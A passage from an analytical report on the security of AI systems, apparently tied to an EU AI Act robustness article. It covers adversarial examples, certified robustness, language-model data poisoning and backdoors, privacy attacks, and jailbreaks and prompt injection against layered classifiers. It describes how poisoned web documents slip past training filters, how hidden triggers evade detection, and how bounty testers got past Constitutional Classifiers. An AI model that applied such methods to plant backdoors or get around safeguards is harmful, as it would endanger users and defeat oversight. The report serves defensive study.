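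Croce and colleagues keep the comparison manageable by accepting only models that have usable gradients, give the same answer each time, and contain no optimisation procedure of their own. They exclude other defences because these often only make attacks harder to run. A standards body that wants a single test for all high-risk systems can't simply exclude products that don't meet these conditions.

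### The current record

The CIFAR-10 figures below come from the leaderboard as of 2 April 2026, and the others come from the benchmark's model collection as of 22 May 2026. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Model | Allowed change per colour value | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 8 levels | 93.68% | 73.71% |
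| CIFAR-10, undefended | 8 levels | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust | 8 levels | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, most robust | 4 levels | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 4 levels | 76.52% | 0% |

The collection omits some published models, including very large ones that have reportedly done better on ImageNet. The undefended ImageNet model is less accurate on unaltered pictures than the robust one because it is smaller.

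On CIFAR-10, the best model misclassifies about 6 of every 100 unaltered pictures, and an attacker can make it fail on about 20 more. Mądry and colleagues' model scores 44.04% under the same test, only slightly below the figure they published, so their original claim has held up. The record for accuracy under attack had reached almost 66% by October 2020. It has risen by about 8 points since then, and the leading model dates from 2024.

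### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues, who built that leading model, wanted to know whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results. For perfect artificial data it has this form:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

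N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The fractions shrink as the developer enlarges the model and the dataset, but E stays the same no matter how much the developer spends.

Bartoldson and colleagues project from this fit that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their record model used slightly more than 10^21 operations, so the projection extends the curve to almost a billion times as much compute. A projection that far out may be badly wrong, and it assumes current methods. They call for more efficient training and better network designs.

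They also asked a small group of people to label attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimate that the attack changes about 10% of all attacked pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. If people no longer see a horse in a picture labelled "horse", a model that gives another label has not really made a mistake. The right target for this test is therefore below 100%, and 74% is closer to human performance than it looks.

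More recent results on text are more encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes. It measures the computation needed to reduce the success rate of a strong gradient-guided attack on test messages to 10%, while keeping accuracy on ordinary messages within two percentage points of its starting value. This computation grew with model size to the power 0.6, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. As a share of the computation used for the original training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

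If this pattern holds elsewhere, providers that use large models could hardly cite cost as a reason to skip adversarial training. But the goal still allows one attack in ten to succeed, and the study tested only one kind of attack at a fixed strength. When training used a weaker attack that inserts random tokens, no model reached the goal, whatever its size, so a defence trained against one attack may do little against a stronger one.

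### Why the problem may be hard

One of several explanations theorists have offered for the slow progress is that robust models need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simplified task with two overlapping clouds of points. A learner can separate the clouds with good accuracy after a single labelled example, but to resist small changes in every coordinate, it needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. The benefit of artificial pictures on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation.

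Another possibility is that robust models exist but are too hard to find. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task in which a modest number of examples is enough in principle to identify a robust classifier. They proved that no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can learn one, though an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to learn. They designed the task for the proof, so recognising faces or tumours may not be hard in the same way.

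*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) develops a third argument, based on geometry in many dimensions. Suppose a model classifies points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and errs on 1% of that surface. On a three-dimensional sphere, the errors can all lie in one small cap, and half of all points are then at least 1.37 away from any error, measured along the surface. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, half of all points lie within about 0.10 of an error, wherever the errors are. Almost every point in such a space is close to almost every sizeable region, so even a very accurate model has errors near most inputs.

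Real photographs, however, occupy a small and highly structured part of the space of possible pictures rather than being spread evenly over a sphere, so the argument may not apply to them. The argument still suggests that a model must become extremely accurate on a whole range of inputs before it can be robust.

People recognise objects despite changes that defeat undefended models, so none of these arguments can show that robust recognition is impossible. But human vision is weaker evidence than it seems. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which altered pictures also fooled people, especially when they had little time to look or when the attack was prepared on a robust network. Because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, these attacks were designed for machines and then shown to people. Such transfer attacks are usually weaker than attacks designed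 for their target, so nobody knows how well people would do against an attack designed for their own brains.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, alters a model's output. Within that size, the guarantee holds against new attacks as well as known ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain such a guarantee for almost any classifier, including large networks whose inner workings are too complicated to analyse.

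The method makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

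$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

This radius measures the overall size of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The guarantee works because altering the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the label probabilities change little. In the worst case, a shift of length r reduces the leading label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). R is the length at which these two probabilities are equal.

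With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads an alteration of this size evenly, each value changes by about 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.4 of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. The ImageNet test in the table allows every value to change by up to four levels, so the total alteration can reach about 6.1, more than nine times the radius.

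More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it makes the copies harder to recognise, so the probabilities get worse. A provider also cannot compute the probabilities exactly. It has to estimate them from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and a confidence of 99.9%. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius for σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9, or 1.25 levels per value if the change is spread evenly. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, with a model that classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly.

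Other methods use the network's structure to prove a guarantee. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 model with such a guarantee, which provably classifies 32.24% of pictures correctly under any change of up to eight levels per value. Its accuracy under the strongest attacks is 32.64%, so the proof covers almost all the pictures on which those attacks fail. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, less than half the accuracy of an undefended model.

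### What the guarantees leave out

A certificate covers only the kind of change that its formula measures. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73, which is outside the radius of 0.64, although it hardly affects what a person sees. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels can produce a change of about 35. Rotating a picture by a few degrees moves almost every edge and can change thousands of values by large amounts. The object in the picture stays the same in each case, but the guarantee no longer applies.

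A small change to an input can also change the correct answer, for instance by removing a faint shadow that is the only sign of a tumour on a scan. A model that keeps its answer would then be stable but wrong. A certificate concerns only whether the output changes, so it is useful only together with evidence that the output was correct.

What counts as a small change is less clear for text. Adding the word "not" to a reference letter can reverse its meaning, whereas a candidate can rewrite an entire CV without changing any fact in it. A job applicant also does not need to keep changes small, because the employer has never seen another version of the file.

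Researchers have used physical objects to fool the kinds of systems that the Act treats as high-risk or regulates through product laws. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face-recognition model fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for someone else. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. In video from a moving car, their classifier misread it as the sign they had chosen in 84.8% of frames. In both studies the attackers knew the model and tested it in isolation. A complete car might also use maps, other sensors and earlier frames, so these results show a weakness in a component and do not measure the likelihood of an accident.

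In medicine, the attacker may be an insider. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, point to billing fraud as a motive, since a clinic could slightly alter a scan so that an insurer's software approves an expensive treatment. Human reviewers may not notice the change. If the scanner digitally signed each image, the signature would reveal later tampering, regardless of the model's robustness.

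How much adversarial robustness matters depends on the product. Tamponi and colleagues consider protection against attacks crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's model forecasting the spread of a virus. A hospital may care more about differences between scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Tamponi and colleagues argue for supplementing general standards with specific ones for each field, which would identify the relevant changes and guide the choice of tests.

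Defending a classifier against attackers can make it less accurate under accidental disturbances such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does improve accuracy on average across many kinds of disturbance, so fog is an exception, though an important one for a camera that has to read road signs.

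## Poisoned training data, tampered models and extracted secrets

Article 15(5) also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. Routine tests tend to miss all three kinds of attack, because a poisoned or leaky model can be as accurate as a sound one.

### How poisoned data changes a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the training examples, so anyone who controls some of the examples can influence the parameters without changing the training program. The forged hiring records described earlier can give the CV tool a backdoor because no genuine record mentions the obscure certificate, so none contradicts the forgeries.

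A cruder attacker may want to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a controlled share of corrupted material. The loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of that share. An attacker therefore has to corrupt a sizeable part of the data to get this effect, far more than a backdoor requires. An ordinary quality test will show this damage, though it will not reveal a backdoor.

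### How many documents a backdoor needs

Language models learn mostly from web text, and anyone can publish on the web. Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are harder to poison than small ones because they train on more text, so the attacker has to plant more of it.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

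At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already means noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

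When developers enlarge their training sets, the attacker therefore has more places to plant a document but needs to do about the same amount of work. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a task. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The seller of the CV tool can't rely on a large set of genuine records to offset a few hundred forged ones.

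Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and the behaviour these backdoors triggered, writing gibberish, is very simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

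### Whether later training removes it

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They built agents, which are language models whose outputs a computer runs as commands. The backdoor made the agent produce a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and used only clean data in every later stage. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

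| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests | Rare trigger that the attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each prompt had 32 attempts, so a figure of 92.7% is compatible with a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. That rate may still be enough for an attacker, since a deployed agent handles many requests and the attack only has to succeed once. Clean training barely weakened the backdoor with the natural trigger, which was still at 92.0% after the first stage of post-training.

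A share of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents, so these results don't show that 250 are enough for an attack of this kind. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues' largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger. Those documents contained slightly more text in total than Souly and colleagues' 250, so a complicated behaviour that has to survive further training apparently needs more poisoned text than gibberish does.

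Planted opinions seem to fade more easily than planted triggers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that praised one company over its rival. Poisoning 0.1% of the text raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors were strongest in the largest model. Planted opinions may fade more easily because fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general bias, but no examples of the trigger.

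### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers, and a program testing a million per second would need about four years to try them all. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of clean tasks. On general benchmarks, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

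The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model activates the backdoor, and other work that spreads the trigger over several parts of a conversation. The seller of the CV tool could therefore test a pre-trained model, find nothing wrong, and then activate a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on hiring records.

### What filters and provenance checks catch

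Developers filter web text before training, mainly to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts comments on public web pages, and followed the comments through an openly published filtering process. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. On those pages, the comment survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the converted pages passed the filters. An attempt on a random page therefore has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

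The filters removed most of the planted material only because they remove most pages with comments. They let through just 7.2% of pages with natural comments, so they barely distinguished poison from ordinary text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the simulation, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

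Even a good filter mostly forces an attacker to plant more poisoned documents. If it catches 99% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to get 25,000 into the data before filtering. Graf and colleagues recommend checking provenance, meaning where each text came from and who could have changed it. A developer could remove user comments, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare a page with older copies to find recent additions. Graf and colleagues have not measured how much poison these checks would stop.

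Provenance checks are more practical for a small, specialised dataset. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model can record who supplied each scan and who changed its label. An insider with permission to edit the labels could still poison the data, but these records would help trace the change.

### Scanning a finished model

In model poisoning, an attacker can train a backdoor into a pre-trained model, alter its parameters directly, or hide conventional malware in its files. Existing malware scanners are designed to catch the malware, but a backdoor in the parameters is harder to find because it consists only of numbers, like the rest of the model.

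Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for such backdoors. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, which often include examples that taught it the backdoor, and checks them for phrases with an unusual effect. For example, a trigger may produce nearly the same output whatever else the prompt contains. The search is easier because part of a trigger phrase often activates the backdoor. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters. But the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft advises against relying on it alone.

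The approach gives a much weaker signal when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

Other detectors have similar gaps. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that the success of methods with high accuracy on standard benchmarks depends heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared several methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably recovered the backdoor, and searching for it was likely to find jailbreaks instead.

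Knowing the trigger helps but does not guarantee a fix. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the triggers could distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly using patterns inside the model. The patterns that revealed the trigger did not necessarily control the triggered behaviour, but switching off certain other patterns suppressed it.

A theoretical result gives defenders some hope against an outsider who can only poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if a model can learn the trigger rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with the model's parameters and equally many examples can learn it too. The proof assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the training labels. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and there may be none before the first incident.

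An attacker who trains the model himself is in a stronger position. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that he can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can detect by querying it. For certain training methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the parameters and the training data. No scanner can therefore guarantee that a model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors.

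### Getting training data out of a model

Confidentiality attacks usually require only query access to the model. They work because a model tends to respond differently to examples it was trained on, for instance with more confidence, than to new ones.

In a strong membership inference attack, the attacker trains many reference models, some with a particular record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied such an attack to language models of up to a billion parameters. It worked, but in practical settings its chance of ranking a random training record above a random outside record was below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

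Large language models are thus fairly hard to attack this way for now. The result is weaker evidence about a hospital's small classifier, whose reference models would cost far less to train. An attack that performs poorly on average can also still identify a few records with near certainty, such as that of the only patient with a rare condition.

Extraction goes further, because the attacker recovers the training text itself. A language model may memorise passages, especially ones repeated often in its training data, and reproduce them when a prompt resembles their beginning. If the CV tool's developer fine-tuned it on old applications, the tool might respond to a former applicant's name with their address. Microsoft's scanner uses the same weakness to recover poisoned training examples from a model. A developer can test for leaks by attempting extraction, but a failed attempt doesn't rule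 out leaks through other attacks.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the one defence with a formal guarantee against these attacks on training data. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Here, ε measures privacy loss, not the size of a change to a picture, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With a small ε, the procedure produces any given model with almost the same probability whether or not a patient's record is in the data, so the model reveals little about that patient.

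Suppose an attacker starts with a 50% belief that the record was included, and δ is zero. With ε = 0.1, the model can raise this belief to at most 52.5%. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no protection. If a provider declares that its system uses differential privacy but doesn't state ε, readers can't tell how strong the guarantee is.

To get the guarantee, developers usually limit how far any one record can move the parameters in a training step, then add random noise to the step. The noise also blurs patterns that the model needs, so accuracy falls, mostly for rare cases. For example, if a hospital publishes its number of patients with some disease and adds noise to reach ε = 1, the figure is off by about one patient on average. That is an error of 0.1% if there are 1,000 patients, but 20% if there are five. Similarly, a diagnostic model that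 is prevented from depending much on any single scan will struggle to learn a disease that appears in only a few. The loss of accuracy varies by task, and more data or a larger ε reduces it.

Differential privacy also limits the influence of one poisoned record, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. For 250 records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(250ε), which is more than 10^108 at ε = 1. Differential privacy does not stop anyone from copying a model through queries or extracting its hidden instructions, because it protects only training records.

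### Building on another company's model

Suppose someone plants documents on the web, a laboratory trains a language model on them, and the seller of the CV tool licenses the model and uses it unchanged. Article 15(5) lists attacks on the "training data set" and on "pre-trained components used in training". The seller has trained nothing, so neither phrase clearly applies. But Nolte and colleagues read the list as non-exhaustive and conclude that a provider has to assess each component of its system, including every model. On that reading, the seller is responsible for addressing a backdoor that came from data it has never seen.

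The checks the seller can run depend on how it gets the model. If it only sends queries to the laboratory's servers, it has neither the training data nor the model's files, so it cannot run Microsoft's scanner. The 2026 amendment requires some original providers to help, but it does not expressly require them to provide the training data. If the seller downloads an open model, it can scan the files, but the developer may not have published the training data. A digital signature shows that the files are the ones the developer released, but it does not show whether the training data was clean.

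A few developers also publish their data and filtering tools. This allows outside audits, but Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use the same information to get poisoned data past the filters. Even the developer may be unable to vouch for text it collected from millions of websites.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a model can do than to guarantee clean data. They suggest isolating an agent from the rest of the computer, giving it only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval for risky commands. If the CV tool's model can return only a score, a backdoor cannot make it delete files or send out applicants' data.

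It can still give the attacker's friends a high score. The seller could look for this by running the same CVs through another company's model and having a person examine large disagreements. The comparison fails if both companies trained on the same poisoned pages.

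## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models

Poisoning requires a way to alter the training data, but any user can attempt a jailbreak, and anyone whose text a model reads can attempt a prompt injection. David C notes that OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider. Developers have made both attacks much harder on their best-defended products, mainly by adding safeguards around the model, but nobody has yet shown that a product resists all such attacks.

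### Why text is harder to defend than pictures

Developers can train an image classifier against the worst change to an image within a fixed limit, but text has no natural limit to train against. A chatbot's user can write anything, in any language and at any length, and can spread a request over many messages. The mathematical certificates of robustness available for image classifiers also do not extend to whole conversations.

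Harmful text is also harder to label than a photo of a cat or a dog. A medical textbook should explain how a nerve agent affects the body but not how to make one, and a lot of chemistry falls between those two cases. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on how detailed and correct it is, and on what the reader already knows. The developer still has to decide which answers the model should refuse, and a stricter rule usually blocks more students, doctors and chemists.

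Prompt injection adds the problem that instructions and data reach the model as one run of text, and a filter can't just remove everything that looks like an instruction. "Please forward this to the finance department" is routine in an e-mail that a user has asked an assistant to handle, but it may be an attack in the small print of a web page. To tell these cases apart, a filter would need information about what the user wants and who wrote the text.

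### What each safeguard catches

Because no single safeguard is reliable, developers use several, so that an attack has to get past all of them. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this "defence-in-depth".

In refusal training, developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model then refuses plain requests and many old jailbreaks, but it may not refuse a request phrased in a new way that differs too much from the training examples. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which summarises two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, anyone who has the model's parameters can also remove the refusals cheaply.

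Input and output classifiers are separate programs, often smaller language models, that run alongside the main model. An input classifier reads the user's message and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer. Both work only if the provider runs the model on its own servers, since someone who downloads an open model can run it without them.

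Monitoring conversations afterwards can reveal patterns that no single message shows, such as an account that triggers the classifiers fifty times in one evening. It comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but the provider can then suspend the account or fix the weakness. OpenAI combines refusal training, classifiers and this kind of later detection for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and is stricter with accounts it considers risky. Account limits mostly hinder people still looking for a jailbreak, because the search usually takes many failed attempts. They are less effective against someone who already has a working one.

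In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how much several of these layers contribute. They used a random tenth of the prompts that paid testers had written to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model without safeguards gave a harmful answer to about 16% of these prompts. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, an additional input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the testers had altered many requests so much that even the model without safeguards gave no useful answer. The testers were also trying to beat a system with classifiers, so the sample may understate how much refusal training does against ordinary users.

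### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a list that permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model writes many requests and answers for each item on the list. The developers then have these translated and rephrased, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, adding harmless examples so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

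Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most harmful requests in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for relevant detail as an unguarded model's. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying (Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720), but nobody got all ten answers with one method. In nine of the 113 reports they submitted, participants got answers to more than six questions.

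The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. The test also exposed problems outside the classifiers. A programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Some answers scored well mainly because they were very long, which reflected a weakness in the marking scheme more than in the safeguards.

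Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success helps an attacker less than it seems. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If making a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and an attacker may find a missing step in a library.

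A second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Adding the classifiers to a model with refusal training reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary traffic refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so most of the inconvenience falls on the people with the most legitimate interest in the subject.

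In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, after which four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. However, the two advertised prizes were $10,000 and $20,000, and a criminal group or a state could afford to spend far more.

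### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that the two classifiers missed some attacks because each checked only half of the conversation, and an answer can look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that checks the question and answer together. It was more robust but required 50% more compute to run.

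To reduce computation, a much simpler check called a linear probe runs before the full classifier. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the answer is blocked. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than two ordinary classifiers do.

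The table compares the designs. Here, a serious weakness means that an attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
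| Two classifiers in sequence, the cheaper one first | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. This is limited evidence that the final design is more robust than the older one. If the two were equally robust, testers would have found between three and four weaknesses on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one (assuming that weaknesses turn up independently). The reduction in computation is far larger than the apparent gain in robustness and hardly in doubt. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

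Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But in their own measurements the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the difference. Even a rate of 0.05% affects many people on a large service. If a chatbot receives ten million queries a day, a filter that blocks 0.05% stops 5,000 of them. If 100 of the day's queries seek help with a weapon, then even if the filter blocks all 100, 98% of the blocked queries come from people who were not trying to build a weapon.

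Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under the conditions that two successful attacks impose. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Attacks have become more expensive on the best-defended topics

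Experts at the UK AI Security Institute tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, to answer questions about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on the first system, but more than seven hours to develop a new one for the second. The time required rose roughly fortyfold, but this result comes from one pair of systems and one of the most heavily defended topics.

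Other topics are often much less well protected. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies (2025), compares five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers train some of their strongest classifiers for a single topic, and topics with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Using data from a public contest on attacking agents, the institute also found that a model's capability, measured by its score on a science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

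The cost of jailbreaking leading models still varied widely in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four of them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports finding no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a similar split, in which simple public techniques yielded tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

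OpenAI's own figures for September 2026 also show progress. In its tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only refusals by the model itself, so other safeguards may stop some of the remaining 8.5%.

### No tested system has proved immune

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

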